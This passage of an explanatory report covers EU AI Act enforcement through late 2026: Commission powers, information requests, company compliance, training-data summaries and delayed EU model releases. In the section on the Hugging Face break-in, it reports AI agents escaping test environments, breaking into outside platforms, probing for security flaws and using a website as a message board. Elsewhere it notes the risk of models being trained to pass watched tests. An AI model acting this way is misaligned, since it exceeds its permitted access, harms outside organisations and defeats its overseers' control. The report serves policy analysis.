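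Raposo argues instead that the Act's main problems lie in its design, so moving the dates mostly gives companies "more time to remain uncertain". The standards are meant to work across sectors as different as healthcare and law enforcement, and she expects that a standard that suits one may be nearly meaningless in another. She also finds that sandboxes offer companies too little in return for close scrutiny. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith are protected from administrative fines but remain liable for any harm they cause.

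Six weeks after Raposo's article appeared, the Commission cited the first standard, so the extra time has produced something. The Omnibus also introduced new rules on machinery and safety components, in addition to changing dates. Raposo's criticism applies better to stand-alone systems such as the CV tool. The Omnibus simplified some of their makers' paperwork, but it did not settle how accurate or fair a system has to be.

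## Can the authorities stop or delay a launch?

The duties on high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, but the Commission can request information, examine the model, take it off the EU market and fine the developer. By early December 2026 it had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information.

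### From a question to a recall

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has four powers over general-purpose models.

| Power | What has to come first | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need to check compliance, or a justified request from the Act's scientific panel | The Commission sets a deadline in each request |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Insufficient answers under Article 91, or a systemic risk to investigate | The Commission sets a deadline for access; the evaluation itself has no time limit |
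| Measures, up to a recall (Article 93) | A finding that the measure is necessary and appropriate | The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

Under the first power, described on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to write and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The AI Office can hold informal talks, which the Act calls a structured dialogue, before it sends a request.

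An evaluation needs more justification. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. To check whether a company complies with the Act, the Office must also have asked for information and received too little. It doesn't have to request information first if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts.

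The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, parameters and the computers that run it, and can demand as much access as the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without this rule, a developer could watch the tests and train the model to pass them.

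The European Commission can ask a company to restrict a model's supply, withdraw the model or recall it, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. These are called requests in the Act, but they work much like orders because a company that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawals have no such condition in the text, although the Commission would struggle to show that one was necessary if it had never examined the model. A company can also offer safeguards during the structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter.

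Companies' rights in this procedure come from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, according to the recital reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page. The Commission must normally give the company ten working days to be heard before it acts, but it can act sooner in urgent cases.

A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose the fine. Each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time in court. A fine does not itself take a model off the market, but the risk of one may persuade a cautious company to test for longer.

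### Can the Commission examine a model before release?

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned" but does not mention release, so whether the office can evaluate a model before release depends on what counts as a general-purpose AI model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web when the powers took effect, reported that the Commission "can evaluate models before release".

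Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* inserts the Act's definitions into the article. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release, and a provider is a company that places a model on the market. Neither a start-up training its first model nor the model itself meets these definitions, so the start-up could argue that the AI Office has nothing to evaluate until launch day.

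The Commission could reasonably reply that developers must notify it of a systemic-risk model, often months before release, and that this duty would make little sense if the Act did not cover unreleased models at all. The Commission also treats all versions from one large training run as a single model, so it could examine an unreleased update of a model already on the market. It could also examine a model that a company has not released but uses internally in a way that counts as placing it on the market.

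The press claim is therefore right for updates and some internal models, but doubtful for a new flagship model. The Court of Justice may have to settle that question.

Even where the Commission may examine a model before release, the company does not have to wait for the result. If the AI Office decides in February 2027 to evaluate the US laboratory's new model, which is due out on 1 March, the laboratory must give access by the deadline but may still launch on 1 March while the evaluation continues. By contrast, under EU medicines law a drug company may not sell a new medicine until it is authorised, so a slow regulator delays the sale.

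The Commission would need an emergency order to stop that launch. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows such an order before formal proceedings begin, and explicitly covers "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available". The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and that the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A thin test report would probably not be enough on its own, but a report showing that the model can break into hospital networks, with no working safeguard, might be.

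It is less clear whether the Commission may give itself this power. It adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and Articles 91 to 93 do not mention emergency orders. A company could argue that the Commission has gone beyond what legislators allowed. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so urgently. An order against a model that had never been on sale would also raise the problem of definitions again.

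### How long the ordinary route could take

Without an emergency order, a model would probably be on sale for months before the Commission could remove it. Suppose the laboratory launches the model and submits its Model Report on 1 March 2027. In this example, the ten working days come from the law and the other periods are invented.

The AI Office reads the report and sends the laboratory questions on 15 March, giving it three weeks to reply. The Office finds the answers inadequate, consults the AI Board and on 26 April orders the laboratory to provide access within two weeks. The Office's evaluators start on 10 May and test for 20 business days, until 7 June. A week later, the Commission tells the laboratory it intends to restrict the model, and the laboratory has until 28 June to respond. By then, Europeans could have used the model for 17 weeks.

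The laboratory could shorten the process by cooperating, or lengthen it by asking for extensions, which the Commission may grant if the request is well founded. A court case would add more time.

Informal talks could change a launch much sooner. If a company learns in a structured dialogue that the AI Office dislikes its cyber safeguards, it may delay a feature for a few weeks to avoid a dispute. Such a delay might never become public, so the Commission may have influenced release dates even though it has published no orders.

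### What national authorities will be able to do

National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, using the powers in the 2019 regulation, as Orrick (2024) explained. They can demand documents, inspect premises without notice, buy products to test them, and ban, withdraw or recall products. The AI Act also gives them access to training and test data and, if other checks are not enough, to source code. They can use these powers to enforce the high-risk duties only once those duties apply.

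Suppose a rejected applicant complains to the German authority in March 2028 about the Dutch firm's CV-screening tool. The authority asks for the technical file and decides that a 5-point gap between men and women is too wide. Under Article 79, it can order the firm to correct or withdraw the tool within at most 15 working days. If the firm does not, the authority can ban the tool in Germany and must inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other member states must also act against the tool, so one country's decision can close the whole EU market to it.

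An authority can also challenge a company's claim that its product is exempt from the high-risk rules. For example, if the authority finds that a supposedly exempt sorting tool profiles applicants, the company has to meet all the high-risk duties.

As with general-purpose models, these powers mostly apply after launch. A national authority can directly delay a release only in a few cases, such as biometric systems for the police, which the authority assesses itself.

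### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident that has most tested the Commission's powers happened just before they took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills when agents running on two of them escaped from the test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

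The Commission's first response was mild. On 31 July, its officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, so Benifei can at most object that it did so too late.

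The criticism fits two other incidents better. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* established in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about what its agents did in May on RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers made that case public and said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. The company also had not reported that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board.

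The Act requires companies to report only "serious incidents", and it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may not have to be reported. This gap also limits the Commission's other powers, because it can hardly question a company about an escape it has not heard of. An unreported escape during testing could be the best warning that a model is not ready for release.

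### What the Commission has asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their heavier duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU, so he saw the process from their side. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

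Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the questions to the news site Euractiv. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers keep people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations
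- how they monitor a model's use after release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request, and risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one either. No company had to postpone a release because of these requests.

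In September, the Commission took a sharper tone. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, so its threat was hard to connect to any particular product.

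Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies behind the summer's incidents. The AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Commission sent further questions, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

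Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

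Opening proceedings would be the first step toward a fine, but the companies could keep selling and releasing models in the meantime. The case would also depend on whether the Act covers a model during internal testing, which is unsettled. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks.

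As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, any order to change, restrict or withdraw a model, or any fine. There was also no public case of the Commission stopping or postponing a launch.

### Does anyone have the staff to check?

The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan. Each of the four risks that developers must assess under the Code of Practice needs its own specialists. An even split would leave nine people per risk to cover every developer that sells a leading model in Europe. The unit could probably examine one or two models thoroughly, but not routinely test each new model before launch, even if the law clearly allowed it.

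The AI Office can hire outside experts, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But the implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had contracts with any AI developer in at least the past 12 months. This rule guards against bias, but it may also count against the most experienced evaluators, because there are few evaluators and many of the most experienced gained their expertise working for developers.

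The member states are further behind. The deadline for telling the Commission which authority would serve as their single contact point was 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing. A country without a contact point may still have inspectors, and governments have more time because the high-risk duties were postponed. But recruiting staff who can judge whether a hiring tool is fair is harder than naming an authority.

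In a November 2026 open letter, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called on EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including computing use and test results.

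A developer that declares 9 × 10^24 training operations for a model is below the threshold for systemic-risk models, so it normally owes the AI Office no Model Report. If the true figure were 2 × 10^25, the AI Office would have to suspect this before it could ask for the hardware records. A false answer could then bring a fine, but only if someone noticed it was false. Whistleblowers may help, and the AI Office has opened a channel for them.

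The Commission denies that it is passive. Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin in October that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps. The law also normally requires the AI Office to ask for information before it evaluates a company's compliance. This helps explain why the first months were spent on questions. It is a weaker explanation for why the Commission has not used its separate power to investigate systemic risks, which does not require it to ask first.

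## How have AI companies responded?

Most of the large Western developers of general-purpose models have signed the Code of Practice. Meta refused, xAI accepted only one of the three chapters, and no Chinese developer has signed. Both signatories and non-signatories now publish summaries of their training data, which few did before the Commission could fine them. There is much less evidence that the Act has changed how companies test their models before release.

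### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code.

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| US companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| European companies | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Pleias |
| Others | AI Studio Delta, Bria AI, Cohere, Dweve, Open Hippo |

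The list of signatories has grown and shrunk since the Code came out. Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories when the Commission first published names on 1 August 2025, and the European Commission listed 28 in April 2026. By September, eight small firms, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, had disappeared from the list and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gives no reason for the changes. Every large developer on the April list was still listed, so the lower number does not suggest that the leading companies are backing out.

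Signing does not mean that a company likes the rules. Mistral signed the Code only weeks after asking for a two-year delay.

### What a company gains by signing

According to the European Commission, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. A signatory can show that it followed a measure in the Code, while other companies must describe their own methods and explain why those methods satisfy the Act. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the Code, which gives them a regular way to learn what the regulator expects.

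Suppose the US laboratory in the earlier examples wants to release a systemic-risk model that only its own staff have tested. If it were a signatory, it would have to show that it had looked early for a qualified outside evaluator and found none, or that its model was no riskier than an earlier one. Otherwise, it could argue that Article 55 of the Act requires evaluations but doesn't specify who must carry them out. Signing reduces the risk of a surprise, because a non-signatory would probably learn only after the launch whether the AI Office accepted this argument.

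### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code appeared, that it would not sign. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, who wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, Kaplan also argued that the Code could slow AI progress in Europe and harm European companies.

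Elon Musk's company xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign only the code of practice's chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It objected that the rest of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were too broad, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety*. Because xAI did not agree to the other chapters, it must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

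Kaplan's complaint about scope has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention independent evaluators, whereas the Code normally requires them. But the Code is voluntary, as the experts who drafted its safety chapter stress in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. A company that thinks a measure exceeds the law can omit it and defend an alternative.

Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason for Meta to refuse to sign the Code, because Meta has to comply with the same brief article of the Act either way, and without the Code it has less guidance on how. But signing does not remove the uncertainty. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code appeared, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret the Code's commitment about who in a company is responsible for systemic risk.

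A week before Meta refused to sign the Code, OpenAI announced that it would sign. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), the company describes the Code as a shared framework for transparency, safety and security, and asks for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". OpenAI also contributed to the drafting, so it had some opportunity to make the Code workable for itself.

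Other critics thought the Code too weak. In March 2025, some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act warned that the third draft had greatly weakened the testing of systemic risks, as Fortune (2025) reported. Major copyright holders complained in the same week that the draft "sets the bar so low" that it would not help authors and performers enforce their rights. They wanted more control over what companies collect for training, whereas xAI, which was criticising the final text, wanted fewer restrictions on it.

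Meta has refused this Code, but not EU rules in general. It has since published training-data summaries for several of its models. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that Meta also accepted the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

### How to tell whether the Act caused a change

A company may do what the Act requires for other reasons. It may have done so for years, another law may require it, or its customers may want it. There is good evidence that the Act influenced a company if the company starts doing something that only the Act requires, does so close to an EU deadline, and names the Act as the reason. A difference between its European and American releases would be stronger evidence, as would an internal record showing that staff added or lengthened a test to satisfy the Code.

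By these standards, the Act's influence varies with the type of document or practice.

| What companies publish or do | Before August 2025 | By December 2026 | Likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, which set out how a company manages severe risks | OpenAI had one from 2023; others followed the 2024 AI summit in Seoul | OpenAI has added a second framework for legal purposes | EU and Californian law |
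| System cards, which describe a model and its tests | OpenAI published them with major releases | It still does | No clear change |
| Outside evaluation | Companies invited outside experts to test models | Anthropic has committed to evaluators with almost the same access as its own risk staff | The safety incidents of 2026 |
| Training-data summaries | Short descriptions, if any | Dozens of summaries based on the EU template | The Act |

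### Have companies changed their testing?

Companies' own documents already contained much of what the Code requires. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including frameworks and system cards, for passages that matched each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

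This is a useful baseline, but it does not show that the companies already complied, because the researchers did not assess compliance and a company can describe a practice without carrying it out. The five companies are also a minority of more than a dozen, and many of the others may not have had the practice at all.

A later study found that most companies' commitments were thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025, four months after the EU duties began. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

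The results bear on the Code in several ways:

- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, whereas the Code requires measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks.
- Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.
- Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.
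- A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would score 54%.

The last figure suggests how much the Code could achieve. Good practices are scattered among companies, and a rule that made each company adopt the best of them would triple the median score. The Code could change companies with weak frameworks the most, but it requires a framework only from companies with systemic-risk models.

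The low scores show that four months of EU duties had not produced detailed public commitments, but they do not prove that companies were breaking EU rules. The benchmark is stricter than the Code in some respects, and the study measured written commitments rather than actual tests. It also used public frameworks, while signatories give the AI Office an unredacted version that may contain more.

OpenAI's newer framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is the clearest case of a safety document written partly for EU law. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026, about two months before enforcement began. It serves as both the public summary of the framework that the Code requires and the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

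The text reflects both laws. It describes severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, the figures in SB 53. It also includes harmful manipulation, which is one of the Code's four compulsory risks but is not among the catastrophic risks that SB 53 lists. Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* notes that OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its older Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI probably restored it in this document, which was written for regulators, because of the EU.

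It is less clear that the return changed any tests. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical and biological weapons and similar threats, and from loss of control. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers for it. The company argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. That argument has some merit, since an influence campaign depends on who uses the model and how many people they reach. But the Code requires an assessment and risk tiers for manipulation before release. Unless the version held by the AI Office contains more, OpenAI has added the category without doing most of the work the Code requires.

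OpenAI describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI (2026)) and points out that it had tested models and published system cards for years. It does not present the EU rules as a turning point. This account is consistent with the Oxford mapping, but a company would also give it if it wanted credit for complying without admitting that it had done so only because of the law.

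The AI Office could compare confidential Model Reports from 2025 and 2026 to see whether companies now test for longer or for more risks. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

### Training-data summaries

There is much better evidence on how companies have responded to the duty to publish a summary of training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the leading companies did not comply at first. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, Google launched Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its 3-series models around the start of December. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the campaign group Open Future, found no meaningful summary for any of them, only very brief descriptions in OpenAI's and Google's model cards.

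A more systematic search by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found four labelled summaries by 20 January 2026, from Hugging Face, Bria AI, the Swiss AI Initiative and the Polish project SpeakLeash. It found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although four of those six had signed the Code's transparency chapter. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. In March, the researchers repeated their criticism of the leading developers in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article for the website Tech Policy Press.

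OpenAI and Anthropic responded more quickly to California's transparency law, AB 2013, than to the EU AI Act. Goodwin (2026) reported that both companies posted descriptions of their training data when the California law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's description shows that the company was willing to publish something about its data when a law took effect, but it was too short to show that the company could easily have completed the EU template.

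AI companies changed their practices in Europe as enforcement approached. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the Commission gained the power to fine companies. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the January study's authors work, continued the count.

| Date | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one |
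|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2026 | 4 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The August figures come from AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and the December figures from its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The summaries are hard to explain without the Act, because they refer to it by name and often follow its template, and many appeared around the date when fines became possible. But the duty alone had little effect on the leading developers for almost a year, so the prospect of a fine probably mattered more.

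In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, but none from Alibaba or from Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3. Between those months, the AI Office questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing some because they had no summary. It did not name the companies, so a link between its questions and the new Chinese summaries is plausible but unproven.

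The summary requirement also did not hold back launches. OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 to European customers without summaries, and the Commission could not yet fine companies for omitting them.

### How good are the summaries?

Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary with 242 checks, such as whether it names the provider and whether it lists the sources of public data. Each check scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and important ones carry more weight. The researchers average the results into a transparency grade, for whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, for whether people such as authors can find the document, understand it and act on it.

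A selection of the grades in December 2026 shows little relation to who had signed the Code.

| Model | Developer | Signed the transparency chapter | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | Yes | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | No | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | No | B | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Yes | C+ | C |
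| Hy3 | Tencent | No | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | No | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Yes | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | No | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | No | D+ | D+ |

Meta, which rejected the Code, has the same grades as Anthropic, which signed it. Most of the best summaries come from small and open projects, which may have less to lose by describing their data.

In August the AI Accountability Lab found that most companies named the web archive Common Crawl as a source but did not say which version they had used. No company listed the websites it had crawled itself, so an author still cannot find out whether a model was trained on their site. The lab accuses most providers of treating the rules as a formality to avoid real compliance.

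A low grade does not prove a breach, however, because the researchers count the template's optional fields as compulsory to reward companies that provide more than they have to. The count of missing summaries is also preliminary. All 46 models on the December list come from companies that have signed the Code, but this is less damning because the list leaves out some developers, such as Alibaba. Some of the 46 may also be covered by an existing summary, since the Commission treats versions from one training run as a single model.

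A German benchmark counts signing the Code as part of good documentation. *MÖVE* (2026) is meant to help public authorities choose a language model, and one of its criteria is how much developers disclose. A companion paper, *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), describes how the researchers assessed 39 models on 21 questions based on the Code's transparency chapter and documentation form. Because signing the Code was one of the criteria, a signatory's higher score would be weak evidence that it documents its models better.

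Even if signatories did document their models better, signing might not be the reason, because careful companies may be more likely to sign. Something similar may have happened with the voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that the companies that joined first generally kept their commitments better. The later companies had had more than 15 months to catch up, so the researchers suspected that the early group's practices had suited the commitments better from the start.

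### Customers and the incidents of 2026

Besides fines, customer demand gives companies a reason to publish information about their models. A ministry that uses the German benchmark can prefer a well-documented model, and a firm that builds a hiring tool needs information from its supplier to meet its own duties. OpenAI maintains a help page for business customers preparing for the Act. Some of this demand is an indirect effect of the Act.

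In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside teams with desks, badges and company laptops who would be free to publish what they found. This is the largest announced change in outside evaluation, but the EU AI Act did not prompt it. As Constantin observed, Amodei's post did not mention Europe. Amodei's main worry was groups of AI agents working together, and his example was the break-in at Hugging Face.

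After a White House meeting at the end of that month, leading AI and technology companies signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). If companies test more thoroughly in 2027, they could be responding to this accord, to the incidents or to the threat of EU fines. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could also count towards the independent testing that the Code requires, and the company may then list them as EU compliance in its next Model Report, even though it hired them for another reason.

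## Have AI models reached Europe later?

Most AI models reached Europe at the same time as the United States, but some arrived later. Between June 2018 and May 2026, four large American developers delayed or withheld about one in nine of their model releases in the EU. Data protection law appears to have been the main reason, and for most of that period the AI Act placed no duties on models. In June 2026, the US government also interrupted European access to two of Anthropic's models with an export order.

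### Counting 375 releases

The fullest evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in mid-2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's researchers compared access to 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the EU and the UK with access in the US. They looked for delays, where a model arrived later than in the US, and non-releases, where it never arrived. They used public sources to judge the most likely primary cause of each, though other causes may also have contributed. They call these judgements tentative.

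| Measure | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| The same as a number out of 375 | About 41 | About 26 |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the model that ranked highest at the time | 71 days, web app only | None |

The study reports 68 delays and non-releases in total. That is very close to 41 plus 26, so the researchers appear to have counted a model twice if it was late in both places. If they had counted each model once, they would have reached 68 only if hardly any model was late in both, which is unlikely for neighbouring markets with similar data laws. It is therefore safer to speak of 68 cases than of 68 models.

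The researchers judged regulation the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%. They attributed nine others to causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The remaining three belong to neither group, perhaps because the public record showed no main cause. Counting all three as caused by regulation would raise its share only to 87%.

Most of the regulatory cases concerned data protection, especially the use of personal data for training. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models, likely in part because a face or voice can identify a person directly.

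Counting releases gives a minor update the same weight as a flagship model, so the researchers also looked at the most capable model at each point in time, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Europeans had to wait for the top-ranked model only once in eight years, when the web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days after the US in 2024. The API was available in the EU immediately, so European firms could build on the model before the public could use the web app.

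The obstacle to releasing the app was more likely to concern the consumer service than the model itself. The AI Act had not yet entered into force, and under it, offering a model through either an app or an API counts as placing it on the market, so a duty on the model would have held back both. Under the GDPR, a company that runs a chatbot is itself responsible for its users' data, whereas it mostly handles API data on behalf of its business customers.

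Delays have become rarer. Among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, the researchers found none that was late in the EU or the UK. They suggest that delays have declined because the companies have turned from research groups into commercial firms with compliance staff and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

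Five months without a delay could partly be luck. The dataset averages about 47 releases a year, or about 20 in five months. If each had an 11% chance of being late, there would be about a one in ten chance that none of the 20 was late. But the companies have probably released models more often in recent years than in 2018, so luck is a less likely explanation.

### Bard and the Llama licences

The causes of delays are much better documented for some models than for others. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the US and the UK in March 2023 and extended it to about 180 countries and territories in May, but left out the EU. In June, Politico reported that Google had postponed the EU launch because Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, had not received enough information about how Bard would protect users' data. The regulator confirmed this reason.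 Google added information and controls for users, and Bard reached the EU in July, about 16 weeks after its US release. EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act at the time.

Most of the evidence about Meta's Llama models comes from Meta itself. In July 2024 the company told the news site Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Under the terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, people living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there had no rights to the multimodal models. Meta repeated the exclusion in April 2025 for Llama 4, where it covered every model because all of them process images.

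The exclusion did not apply to people who used a finished product, so it affected European developers and researchers most. An Italian could use an American company's app built on Llama 4, but an Italian start-up had no licence to build a competing one.

Meta's choice of models is strong evidence that the AI Act's heaviest duties were not the reason it withheld some of them from the EU. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 there, including a text model with 405 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The largest multimodal model Meta withheld two months later was built around a text model with 70 billion parameters, whose training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold. A company trying to avoid the systemic-risk duties would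 have withheld the first model and released the second.

Meta told Axios that its difficulty was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. The timing fits this explanation, since Meta had paused its plans to train on European users' posts in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. But Meta was also campaigning for looser rules, and withholding a popular free model put pressure on the EU. Public statements cannot show how much each motive counted.

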